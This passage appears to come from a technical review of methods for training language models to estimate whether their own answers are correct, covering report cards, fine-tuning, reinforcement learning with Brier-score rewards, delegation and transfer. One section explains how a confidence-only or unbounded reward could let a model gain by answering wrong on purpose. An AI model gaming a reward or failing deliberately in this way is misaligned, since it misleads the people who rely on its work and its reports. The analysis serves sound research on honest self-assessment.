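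Some models also had trouble using the card. MobileLLM's card gave "bad" for every dataset and subject, so the model could have been right most of the time by repeating that word. Yet its accuracy on programming questions fell by 43 points. Fine-tuning may therefore have helped Llama 3.2 3B by teaching it to judge individual questions, or only by sparing it from interpreting a long prompt.

Large reasoning models often predicted their grades well without a report card. Adding one lowered GPT OSS 20B's average accuracy by 1 point and raised GPT OSS 120B's by 8. Size alone wasn't enough, since Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning first, gained 37 points on average and 67 on factual trivia. Llama 3.3 70B was also the model doing the grading, yet it couldn't reliably predict its own verdicts without the report card.

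These comparisons are inexact because Ashley and colleagues measured the unaided predictions on the training questions and the other two methods on separate test questions. The competition mathematics set was also small, with only 22 questions for training and 8 for testing, so each test question counted for 12.5 points of accuracy.

A report card needs no training and works with closed models. A developer can update it by regrading some answers and editing the text. However, the card lengthens every prompt, and a shorter version without the subject grades and descriptions worked notably worse.

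### A thousand graded answers

The argument that prompting isn't enough goes back at least to Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. They tested open models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on MMLU, with and without the answer options. Each model answered each question once, then estimated the probability that its answer was correct. The prompted estimates were either percentages the model wrote or P(True).

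On questions without answer options, prompted estimates were badly calibrated, and more capable models were no better calibrated than weaker ones. More capable models ranked their answers slightly better, but even the best prompted model ranked its answers much worse than Llama 2 7B, the weakest of the fine-tuned models. The researchers concluded that prompting alone was insufficient. This was reasonable for the models they had, but recent models' strong results on trivia show that it doesn't hold for every model and task.

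Fine-tuning needed fairly little data. Kapoor and colleagues used about 20,000 graded answers from 16 datasets, but 1,000 worked almost as well and were enough to beat the untrained methods. After about 5,000, extra examples helped less and less.

They also tested a condition missing from the comparison by Yax and colleagues, an output layer trained on an unchanged model. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, this layer alone beat prompting. When the questions had no answer options, good results required both LoRA training inside the model and a prompt asking whether the answer was correct. Some of the benefit of fine-tuning therefore comes from reading the activations directly, but changing what the model computes can add more.

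In a user study, 181 people took a multiple-choice exam with help from Mistral 7B, seeing its answer and a confidence score for each question. They largely ignored random scores, but when the scores came from a fine-tuned model, they were more likely to accept high-confidence answers. These scores helped the weakest participants more than they raised average accuracy, and the researchers describe the result as preliminary.

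### How much of the gain is rescaling

A user with graded answers could also use them to rescale the prompted estimates. Changing the model is justified only if fine-tuning gives better estimates than this rescaling does.

Kapoor and colleagues tried one such correction, temperature scaling. In its usual form for two outcomes, it replaces an estimate f with

f^(1/T) / (f^(1/T) + (1 − f)^(1/T)),

where T is a number chosen to fit the graded answers. Written percentages remained badly calibrated afterwards, although they ranked answers about as well as the weaker forms of fine-tuning. This seems to count against rescaling, but temperature scaling can't repair severe overconfidence. With T = 4, it turns 0.9 into 0.63, and no positive T can bring it below 0.5. If the model is right only 40% of the time when it writes "90%", an error of at least 0.1 remains.

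Platt scaling doesn't have this limit. It converts the estimate to z = log(f/(1 − f)) and then uses

1/(1 + e^−(az + b)),

with a and b fitted to the graded answers. The constant b can move every estimate up or down. With a = 1 and b = −2.6, an estimate of 0.9 becomes 0.4. This is the correction that helped in the experiments by Kaddour and colleagues and by Li and colleagues.

Steyvers and colleagues did not rescale their prompted estimates, and rescaling alone could have produced much of the calibration gain they found from fine-tuning. On GSM8K, a forecaster that always predicted the model's average accuracy would have a calibration error near zero, compared with 0.06 for the fine-tuned model. A hundred graded answers are enough to estimate that average with a standard error of at most 0.05.

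The improvement in AUROC on GSM8K, from 0.53 to 0.77, can't come from rescaling the estimates, because rescaling leaves their ranking unchanged. Rescaling also can't explain most of the gain that Yax and colleagues report, a rise from 0.04 to 0.73 in the correlation between estimates and accuracy. Multiplying the estimates by a constant or adding a constant to them doesn't change that correlation, and a nonlinear correction would be unlikely to raise it nearly that much. Yax and colleagues report no calibration scores for whole datasets, so their results don't show whether the trained estimates were too high or too low overall.

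How useful a gain in AUROC is depends on where it starts. Suppose a model is right half the time and answers only the half of the questions it rates highest. If the ratings of right and wrong answers follow two normal curves of equal width, raising AUROC from 0.53 to 0.77 would raise the share of its answers that are correct from 52% to 70%. On TriviaQA, AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.86, which by the same calculation would raise the share from 68% to 78%. On MetaMedQA, AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.75, which would raise the share only from 65% to 68%.

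A change in training can also affect ranking and calibration differently. Kapoor and colleagues added a penalty that kept the fine-tuned model's predictions close to those of the original. The penalty reduced average calibration error from 0.299 to 0.108 but raised AUROC only from 0.702 to 0.716. Reporting calibration alone would overstate the improvement in self-assessment, because the model became only slightly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

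The table lists what each comparison kept the same and what else changed between the prompted and the trained estimates.

| | Ranking | Calibration | Kept the same | Also changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yax and colleagues | Correlation from 0.04 to 0.73 | Not reported for whole datasets | Models, test questions, target | Written number replaced by an output layer |
| Steyvers and colleagues | AUROC from 0.53 to 0.77 on GSM8K and from 0.71 to 0.75 on MetaMedQA | Error from 0.75 to 0.06 on GSM8K and from 0.23 to 0.18 on MetaMedQA | Models, test questions, written format; accuracy nearly the same | Little else, but no rescaled baseline |
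| Ashley and colleagues | Not measured separately | Not measured separately | Models, judge, one-word format | Test questions |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Weakest fine-tuned model better than the best prompted one | Better than written percentages even after temperature scaling | Question sets, one graded answer per question | Form of the estimate in most comparisons |

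## The case for reinforcement learning instead

Better estimates are less useful if training for them makes the model worse at answering questions. When the same weights both answer and assess, a decline in ability also makes the estimates too high, because the model learned to estimate from results from before the decline.

The loss of accuracy from fine-tuning varies between studies. The models that Steyvers and colleagues fine-tuned kept nearly all their accuracy, while those of Yax and colleagues couldn't answer questions with the added weights in place. In *Capability Self-Assessment*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) measured the loss in six models and argue that reinforcement learning avoids it.

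### How the training works

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies the exact text the model should write. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own assessments, a program scores only their final verdicts, and training makes high-scoring assessments more likely. The model can therefore use any reasoning that leads to good verdicts.

Yang and colleagues used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization. For each question, the model writes 16 assessments without solving the question. Each assessment ends in a decision either to solve the question or to delegate it to a stronger model. The reward R is +1 if the decision matches the question's label and −1 if it doesn't. The algorithm then computes

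advantage = (R − mean reward)/(standard deviation of the rewards)

over the 16 assessments. It raises the probability of assessments with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest.

Suppose the label is "delegate", and the model chooses to delegate in four assessments and to solve in 12. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Each of the four correct assessments has an advantage of 1.73, and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58, so training makes the model more likely to delegate this question and others it represents similarly.

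If all 16 assessments agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. This was a serious obstacle for the untrained Qwen3 models, which chose to solve almost everything. Yang and colleagues therefore first trained these models on questions whose 16 assessments included both decisions. Without this warm-up, Qwen3-8B still chose to solve 484 of 490 mathematics test problems after training.

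Reinforcement learning may do less damage because it makes the model more likely to write text it already produces, whereas supervised fine-tuning can push it toward text it would rarely produce. Yang and colleagues also penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour. But reinforcement learning requires just as much grading, since it uses the same labels, and it needs more computing power. Each run used four graphics processors, compared with one or two for supervised fine-tuning.

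### Ability before and after training

To make the labels, Yang and colleagues had each model attempt every question five times before training. A mathematics problem got the label "solve" if at least one answer was correct. A science question needed three correct answers, because a model could guess on multiple-choice questions. The mathematics problems ranged from school exercises to the AIME, a difficult US competition, and the science questions came from MMLU-Pro. They used four Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and two OLMo2 models, with 7 and 13 billion.

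The researchers compared reinforcement learning with three forms of supervised fine-tuning. One trained the model to write only the label. The other two trained it to write a reason and then the label, using reasons written either by the model itself or by a much larger "teacher" model. After training, each model attempted the test questions five more times, and the researchers scored its decisions against these new results.

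Their main score, macro-F1, averages the F1 scores for "delegate" and "solve", giving the two decisions equal weight. F1 for "delegate" is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of delegated questions that the model should have delegated) and recall (the share of questions it should have delegated that it did). On mathematics, Qwen3-4B would score 0.43 by always choosing to solve and about 0.47 by delegating the right number of problems, chosen at random.

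The table gives averages over the six models. "Accuracy kept" is accuracy after training as a share of accuracy before.

| | Macro-F1, mathematics | Accuracy kept, mathematics | Macro-F1, science | Accuracy kept, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.57 | 100% | 0.48 | 100% |
| Supervised, label only | 0.48 | 33.7% | 0.40 | 19.9% |
| Supervised, model's own reasons | 0.71 | 88.4% | 0.61 | 87.5% |
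| Supervised, teacher's reasons | 0.70 | 90.5% | 0.62 | 82.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.82 | 100.8% | 0.64 | 102.0% |

Reinforcement learning also left the models' abilities on individual questions nearly unchanged. In a mathematics and programming check of the two smallest Qwen3 models, the solve-or-delegate label changed for 4.5% of questions after training. Even without training, about 5.4% of the labels would have changed by chance between two samples of five answers.

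Supervised fine-tuning did better in some cases than its averages suggest. On mathematics, label-only training of Qwen3-8B scored 0.76, against 0.77 for reinforcement learning, and kept 89% of the model's accuracy. On science, Qwen3-8B scored 0.62 with either reinforcement learning or the teacher's reasons. Qwen3-14B scored higher on science with either kind of written reasons (0.61 and 0.60) than with reinforcement learning (0.57).

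An earlier version of the paper also included a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. On science, the model scored 0.49 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.59 after supervised fine-tuning on its own reasons. Reinforcement learning also lowered its accuracy by 13%, and with further training it delegated every question. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum level of ability for the method to work.

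The high scores on mathematics are largely due to the mixture of easy and hard sources. A model can do well by recognising AIME problems and delegating most of them. To measure this effect, the researchers shuffled each model's decisions among problems from the same source. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.80 to 0.70, still well above the 0.47 for random delegation. Most of its advantage over chance therefore came from how often it delegated problems from each source. The remaining 0.10 came from distinguishing problems within a source, and this contribution ranged from 0.03 to 0.10 across the six models.

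The models trained on written reasons seemed to learn how often to delegate, but not which questions to delegate. Qwen3-4B should have delegated 18.2% of the mathematics problems. After training on the teacher's reasons, it delegated 17.6%, but many of those were problems it could solve. This may be partly because the researchers gave the teacher the correct label and asked it to justify that label. The model therefore practised justifying decisions that had already been made, which may not have taught it how to make them.

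A different drawback of label-only training is that the model can't reason before deciding. But this may not matter much once a model has learned to assess itself. When Yang and colleagues asked models trained by reinforcement learning to give the decision before the analysis, macro-F1 fell by only 0.3 to 4.7 percentage points.

A user who can sample several answers may not need to train the model at all. On science, a rule based on agreement among three answers scored 0.76 for Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.64 for reinforcement learning, and 0.71 for OLMo2-7B, compared with 0.69. Reinforcement learning did better on mathematics, scoring 0.80 to the rule's 0.78 for Qwen3-4B and 0.89 to 0.81 for OLMo2-7B. The agreement rule also needed 500 graded questions to set its threshold, and it requires three full solutions before the model can decide whether to delegate.

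### Lost knowledge or lost format

Some of the losses from label-only training are too large to be explained by lost knowledge. The science questions had about ten options each, so a model that had forgotten all its science could still get about 10% right by guessing. Yet three of the six models kept less than 7% of their original accuracy. Most likely, they stopped giving readable answers, perhaps writing "delegate" instead of the letter of an option. Yang and colleagues don't report how often this happened. If the problem was mainly the format, the models may have kept their knowledge, and including some ordinary questions in the training data might have prevented the collapse.

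The loss of ability also lowered the assessment scores, because the researchers scored each model against its own new results. Over three passes through the science training data, label-only training made Qwen3-4B's decisions agree more and more with the original labels, which reflected its performance before training, and less and less with labels based on its new results.

Those predictions could still be useful to a developer who keeps the original model for answering questions, either by storing a second copy or by switching off the LoRA weights after the assessment. Retention matters most when the developer uses the same weights for both assessment and answering.

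The original comparison also put supervised fine-tuning at a disadvantage by giving it a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) ten times that used for reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues addressed this in a separate experiment with two Qwen3 models and also tried several ways to preserve the models' ability. The table gives macro-F1, with the retained accuracy in brackets.

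| | 1.7B, mathematics | 4B, mathematics | 1.7B, science | 4B, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, better of two learning rates | 0.64 (72.4%) | 0.67 (97.3%) | 0.58 (84.5%) | 0.60 (88.6%) |
| LoRA | 0.73 (99.0%) | 0.62 (100.1%) | 0.51 (100.0%) | 0.54 (99.5%) |
| Penalty for drifting from the original model | 0.63 (90.6%) | 0.66 (97.5%) | 0.60 (92.0%) | 0.59 (90.4%) |
| Ordinary questions mixed in | 0.63 (94.6%) | 0.75 (100.2%) | 0.55 (82.0%) | 0.61 (96.4%) |
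| Same warm-up questions as reinforcement learning | 0.69 (72.2%) | 0.71 (97.4%) | 0.59 (82.1%) | 0.65 (89.0%) |
| Probe on the unchanged model | 0.70 (100%) | 0.71 (100%) | 0.55 (100%) | 0.56 (100%) |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.84 (100.3%) | 0.85 (102.8%) | 0.66 (101.3%) | 0.67 (101.5%) |

Supervised training doesn't have to damage the model. LoRA kept at least 99% of the model's accuracy in every case, and a probe can't reduce accuracy because it doesn't change the model's weights. Mixing ordinary questions into the training data worked well for the 4B model, but the 1.7B model still lost 18% of its accuracy on science.

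Reinforcement learning had the highest macro-F1 in all four columns, so its advantage wasn't limited to retention. The lead was large on mathematics, but for the 4B model on science it was only 0.67 to 0.65, which is within the variation between runs.

But this experiment doesn't test the strongest supervised alternative. All the supervised versions except the probe learned from reasons the teacher wrote while seeing the correct label. None used LoRA to train a numerical estimate on sampled success rates, as Yax and colleagues did with exact success rates. The results favour reinforcement learning over training on justifications, but they don't show that it beats training on success rates.

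### Deciding when to delegate

A model that can identify problems it can't solve could run on a user's own device and send only those problems to a larger model. Yang and colleagues tested this on 490 mathematics problems, using models trained by reinforcement learning to estimate their own success, with Qwen3-235B-A22B as the larger model.

| Share of problems solved | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
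| Small model alone | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Untrained small model decides when to delegate | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Random delegation, same number of problems as the trained model | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Trained small model decides when to delegate | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Large model alone | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The trained 4B model delegated 73 problems, and the system solved 52 more problems than the 4B model did alone. Delegating 73 problems at random would have added about 12 correct solutions. The assessments were therefore useful in practice, although the system still solved fewer problems than the large model.

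The solve-or-delegate label isn't ideal for this purpose. Each small model gets one attempt in use, but one correct answer in five was enough for the label "solve". For a success rate of p, the probability of getting that label is

1 − (1 − p)⁵.

If a model has probability p = 0.2 of answering a problem correctly on each attempt, its chance of at least one correct answer in five is 0.67. A positive label becomes more likely than not once p exceeds about 0.13, so the training often rewards a model for attempting problems that it will probably get wrong. The results don't depend heavily on this threshold, though. Macro-F1 on mathematics was 0.83 when a positive label required three correct answers in five instead of one.

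Delegating is also pointless if the larger model will fail. In an experiment on science questions with Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-32B, the small model's answers were wrong 49.1% of the time, but even perfect delegation would have raised accuracy by only 29.9 percentage points. Yang and colleagues therefore changed the reward to the expected accuracy of whichever model would answer, minus a penalty for delegating. At the same rate of delegation, this gave higher accuracy than the other practical methods they tried. With a high penalty, however, the small model learned never to delegate.

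The penalty was built into the reward, so changing it meant training another model. A model that gives a probability is more flexible, since users can choose their own threshold.

### Rewarding an honest probability

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to state a probability. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) train a model to answer a question and then state its confidence q that the answer is correct. Unlike Yang's decisions, this is an estimate made after answering.

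Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward doesn't depend on q, so an answer with a 0.6 chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.6 whether the model states 60% or 100%. Because the reward doesn't discourage overconfidence, q can drift upwards as training changes the model in other ways.

Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier score from the reward:

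R = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The best choice of q is therefore p. For p = 0.6, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns only 0.20. When q equals p, the expected reward is p², so the model also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 0.3 chance of being correct would earn at most 0.09 on average.

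The reward for correctness is essential. If the reward were only −(q − y)², an honest model with p = 0.6 would earn −0.24 on average. It could earn the maximum of 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

The choice of scoring rule also matters. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected score is best when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its probability of being correct, p. The logarithmic score, log q for a correct answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, is also proper, but its penalty is unbounded. If it were added to a reward of 1 for correctness, a model with p = 0.6 that reported q = 0.6 would have an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07. An answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would earn 0, so training could favor wrong answers. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded proper scoring rules avoid this problem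 if the reward for correctness is large enough.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, use a reward that guards against deliberate failure in models that answer yes or no when asked whether they know something. A correct answer earns 2 points with "yes" and 1 with "no", while a wrong answer earns 0 with "yes" and 1 with "no". If p is the model's chance of answering correctly, "yes" earns 2p on average and "no" always earns 1, so "yes" is better when p is above 0.5. Failing on purpose therefore never earns more than an honest attempt. But when p is below 0.5, it earns the same as an honest attempt followed by "no", so the reward gives the model little incentive to improve on hard questions.

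Park and colleagues make random changes to copies of the model's weights and combine the changes according to the reward each one earns, instead of using the usual kind of reinforcement learning. Accuracy on trivia questions rose in four of the five models they trained and fell by one percentage point in the other. Yang's method doesn't reward a model for failing deliberately, because the labels stay fixed during training, but the labels go out of date if the model's ability changes. Damani's reward uses the model's current answers, so it stays up to date as the model improves.

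### Results with the Brier reward

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. They removed some or all of the necessary information from two thirds of the questions, so the model had good reason to be unsure. They trained other copies on mathematics. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy as a classifier to judge the answers of a model trained only for correctness.

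| | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Mathematics: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Reward with the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 |

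The correctness reward left the model's confidence almost useless. On HotpotQA, the model's calibration error of 0.37 equaled its error rate and its AUROC was 0.50, the same as if it had always stated 100% confidence. Calibration error fell during this training only because accuracy rose. On six other sets of questions, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The Brier reward lowered it to 0.21 on those sets.

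Adding the Brier score to the reward lowered accuracy on the training tasks by less than one percentage point. The estimates improved less than one would infer from the calibration figures. On HotpotQA, the model's Brier score was 0.21, and a constant estimate equal to its accuracy would have scored about 0.235.

Changing the reward improved calibration more than reasoning about uncertainty did. On HotpotQA, the model trained only for correctness had a calibration error of 0.37, which fell only to 0.34 when it was asked to analyse its uncertainty. The model trained with the Brier reward had an error of 0.09 without this analysis and 0.03 with it.

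The separate classifier is the more direct challenge to reinforcement learning, because it is a form of supervised fine-tuning that can't harm the answering model. It was slightly worse than the Brier reward on HotpotQA, but it ranked answers much better on mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with the Brier reward's 0.67. Its drawback is that it requires training and running a second large model.

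When a model writes its confidence number straight after the answer, supervised and reinforcement learning can have the same objective. ConfTuner, the supervised method of Li, Wu and colleagues, calculates the average Brier score over every number the model might write, while reinforcement learning estimates that average by sampling. Sampling becomes necessary when the model reasons before giving the number, because there are too many possible chains of reasoning to score them all. Reinforcement learning is therefore most useful when the reasoning improves the estimate, or when a developer wants to train the answer and the confidence together.

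Damani and colleagues also combined the two methods on mathematics. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on 500 examples with analyses of uncertainty written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.78, matching the separate classifier, and accuracy on mathematics barely changed. But on five sets of questions from other subjects, accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the supervised step and 47.8% before any training. Even a short round of supervised fine-tuning may therefore reduce abilities in other subjects, and a test on the training subject wouldn't reveal the loss.

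## Whether the trained estimate holds on unfamiliar questions

Developers can easily grade answers to trivia and school mathematics, but users ask about many other things. Training may teach a model a general skill, such as noticing when it is unsure, which would help in any subject. It may instead teach the model which kinds of question it tends to get right, which would help little with new kinds. Either would produce good estimates on questions like those in the training set, so researchers have to test the model on other kinds of question to tell which it learned.

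### From trivia to arithmetic, code and prose

Kadavath and colleagues trained their 52-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA alone to predict, before answering a question, its success rate on that question, which they call P(IK). They then tested it on arithmetic, Python programming, the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and LAMBADA, where a model supplies the last word of a passage. For comparison, they trained another version on trivia, arithmetic, Python and LAMBADA together. In the scores below, a question counts as known if more than half of the model's sampled answers were correct.

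| | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Python | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the model ranked questions better than chance on every task, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones on the new tasks. AUROC was higher for arithmetic than for trivia, though this may only reflect the mix of questions.

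The estimates were often far off, and mostly too low. On LAMBADA, the model gave low estimates to nearly every question, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always estimating 0.5. On arithmetic, the estimates ranked the questions well, so most of the error probably came from their overall level. A user with some graded arithmetic answers could correct that with Platt scaling. Rescaling wouldn't be enough on LAMBADA, because the ranking was poor too.

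GSM8K is the best test of whether varied training helps on new tasks, because neither version was trained on it. AUROC rose from 0.624 to 0.752 with varied training, but the estimates went from mostly too low to too high. The gain might reflect a more general skill, or come from the arithmetic in the training set, which resembles school mathematics more than trivia does. Training on several tasks without numbers would help show which explanation is right.

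### Added articles and hints

Kadavath and colleagues also compared estimates for the same questions with and without relevant information in the prompt. When they asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model's estimate was 18%. It rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Relevant articles also raised the average estimate across TriviaQA, and shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer was easier to find.

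The researchers' experiments with hints are more informative than this test, which an estimate could pass by rising whenever the prompt contained extra text. They added part or all of a worked solution to GSM8K problems, and the estimate generally rose as they showed more of the solution. Solutions to unrelated problems lowered the estimate. Solutions that led to a wrong answer produced lower estimates than correct solutions did, but still partly fooled the model.

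None of the training questions came with articles or hints. The topic stayed the same, so a model that had only memorised its success rate on each topic would not have reacted this way. These results therefore suggest that the model learned a more general skill. But the wrong solutions also point to a possible weakness. A plausible mistake can make a model settle on a wrong answer, which may raise its estimate.

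### What the trained estimates track

Yax and colleagues compared their fine-tuned estimates with both the true success rate and output consistency, which is how strongly a model's answers concentrate on one option, whether or not it is correct.

For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the estimates correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with the success rate (0.81). On arithmetic, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with the success rate. The other models' estimates mostly followed the same pattern, correlating more strongly with consistency on medical and general academic questions and with the success rate on arithmetic.

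The medical estimates form a U when plotted against the success rate. They are rightly high for questions that the model nearly always answers correctly. They are lower for questions in the middle, and slightly too low. Where the success rate is close to zero, many of the estimates are high again. These are questions on which the model keeps choosing the same wrong option.

For medical questions, the model's estimates are roughly linear in the consistency of its answers. For arithmetic, they are linear in its success rate. Plotted against consistency, the arithmetic estimates form a sideways U, because they are either very high or very low when the answers are very consistent. The model can therefore tell the arithmetic questions it reliably gets right from those it reliably gets wrong.

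### A question with the same wrong answer every time

Suppose a model repeatedly answers a multiple-choice medical question about which nerve supplies the superior oblique muscle of the eye. The correct answer is the trochlear nerve, but the model always chooses the oculomotor nerve, which supplies most of the other eye muscles. Its success rate on this question is 0 and its consistency is 1.

An estimate based only on consistency would be the same for this question as for one that the model always answers correctly. If 80% of the model's fully consistent answers are correct, the single estimate that minimizes average squared error across them is 0.8. The model would therefore estimate 0.8 for the nerve question, when the correct estimate is 0.

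The estimate of 0.8 is calibrated, because the model succeeds on 80% of the questions that receive it. But a user who set a threshold above 0.8 to avoid the confident errors would also reject every correct answer that is fully consistent.

Yax and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B never estimated a success rate below 25% on the medical questions, although its actual rate was lower on many of them. The same reasoning explains this. A model that chooses evenly among four options succeeds 25% of the time. If it chooses one option more often than the others, and its most frequent answers are right more often than chance, its expected success rate is higher than 25%. An estimate below 25% would require evidence that the most frequent answer is wrong, and low consistency only indicates that the model doesn't choose any one answer much more often than the others.

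A model may have no internal evidence that its answer is wrong. Yax and colleagues point out that training text contains false claims, which a model can learn as firmly as true ones. Both could then produce the same internal signal, and only outside feedback, such as a graded answer, would reveal the mistake.

### Distance from the training questions

The researchers suspected that arithmetic was different because its test questions were so similar to its training questions. The test questions multiplied a number by a single digit, and the training set contained additions and subtractions with single digits and harder multiplications. The medical models, by contrast, had to estimate their success in new topics such as ophthalmology.

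Yax and colleagues evaluated every trained model on the test questions from all five datasets. They measured how strongly the estimates correlated with the success rate, then subtracted the estimates' correlation with consistency. A positive difference means the estimates followed the success rate more closely than they followed consistency.

| Training questions | Test questions | Difference in correlation |
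|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | General academic and medical | −0.14 |
| General academic or medical | All five datasets | −0.13 |

The models trained on arithmetic learned to recognise mistakes they made consistently in arithmetic. This didn't carry over to other subjects, where their estimates depended on how consistent their answers were.

The researchers then looked at individual questions. They used a separate language model to turn each question into a list of 1,024 numbers, with similar lists for questions of similar meaning. The cosine distance between two lists is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 when they point in the same direction. The researchers averaged the distances from each test question to its 100 nearest training questions, and compared the result with

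|success rate − estimate| − |consistency − estimate|.

This quantity is positive when the estimate is closer to consistency. For the nerve question, where the estimate is 0.8, it is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Across all the test questions, its correlation with distance was 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of its variation (0.49² = 0.24).

That correlation may be due more to arithmetic than to distance in general. About 24,000 of the 38,581 test questions were arithmetic, so a simple contrast between arithmetic and everything else could produce much of it. Yax and colleagues also retrained the models with the output layer taking activations from the middle of the network instead of the end. The estimates for arithmetic then no longer followed the success rate much more closely than consistency, and the correlation with distance fell to 0.07, so it is less clear that distance matters among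 ordinary factual questions.

The estimates still tracked consistency after the change, so it is unlikely that the original output layer had just copied the option probabilities, which the model computes at the end of the network. But the estimates were less accurate overall, with their average correlation to the success rate at 0.55 instead of 0.73.

On academic and medical questions, the estimates began to follow consistency early in training. With more training, they matched the success rates of the training questions almost perfectly, but on new topics they still followed consistency more closely than the success rate. The later training had mostly taught the models their results on individual questions. On arithmetic, the estimates quickly switched from following consistency to following the success rate, on both training and test questions.

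A developer who checks the estimates only on training questions or close variants could therefore conclude that the model detects its confident errors, even though it could miss most such errors in a new subject.

### Transfer to mathematics, science and code

Yang and colleagues report more encouraging results for their models that choose between solving and delegating. The table gives macro-F1 before and after reinforcement learning.

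| Test subject | Training subject | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | None | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics | Science | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Science | None | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Science | Science | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Science | Mathematics | 0.63 | 0.51 |

On mathematics questions, training on science worked almost as well as training on mathematics. Transfer from mathematics to science was weaker. After training on mathematics, the 4B model scored 0.51 on science, about the same as delegating the right number of questions at random (0.50).

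A model can score well on mathematics by delegating most of the competition problems, so the strong transfer there doesn't require much self-knowledge. Transfer also occurred without reinforcement learning, as the 4B model scored 0.75 on mathematics after supervised fine-tuning on science labels alone.

Other studies find that transfer depends on the subjects and the method. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), training on HotpotQA improved confidence estimates on medical cases, but training on medical cases did not help on HotpotQA. Kale's predictors, trained on factual questions, worked well on new sets of factual questions but much worse on mathematics. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a separate confidence estimator trained on mathematics had an AUROC of 0.726 on factual questions, compared with 0.624 to 0.667 for three alternatives.

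Yang and colleagues also tested their models on 722 Python problems without further training. The untrained models delegated at most two of them. Training on mathematics raised the 1.7B model's macro-F1 from 0.36 to 0.64, and training on science raised the 4B model's from 0.41 to 0.63.

Some of this improvement came from delegating more often. A model that never delegates scores zero on the "delegate" half of macro-F1. If each model had delegated the same number of problems but picked them at random, the 1.7B model would have scored about 0.46 and the 4B model about 0.47. Delegating more often therefore accounts for roughly a third of the smaller model's gain and a quarter of the larger one's.

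The rest came from choosing the right problems. The 1.7B model solved 67% of the problems it chose to solve itself and 15% of those it chose to delegate. When Yang and colleagues repeated their shuffling test on these problems, the real decisions scored at least 7.8 standard deviations above the shuffled ones, so the models were not just recognising which collection a problem came from.

Even so, across both model sizes and both training subjects, the models tried to solve between 65% and 80% of the problems they failed. The 1.7B model trained on mathematics, for example, failed about 305 problems and had delegated only 105 of them. Some of the failed attempts were probably bad luck on problems that the model could often solve.

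Results were similarly mixed on a smaller set of 180 problems labeled by difficulty. The 4B model trained on mathematics chose to solve 99% of the easy problems, 80% of the medium ones and 33% of the hard ones. Its success rates were 76%, 32% and 18%, respectively. It attempted fewer problems as they got harder, but still attempted far too many of the medium ones.

### Good rankings with undetected errors

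The results from Yang and Yax don't necessarily conflict, because an estimate can rank questions well without detecting any confident errors. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions the same way every time and is right on 80 of them. On another 100 questions, it guesses evenly among four options. An estimator based only on the model's consistency gives 0.8 to every question in the first group, including the 20 the model gets wrong, and 0.25 to every question in the second.

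These estimates are perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.78, whereas exact success rates would give 0.91. The estimator is useful, but it gives the 20 consistent errors the same high estimate as the 80 consistent successes.

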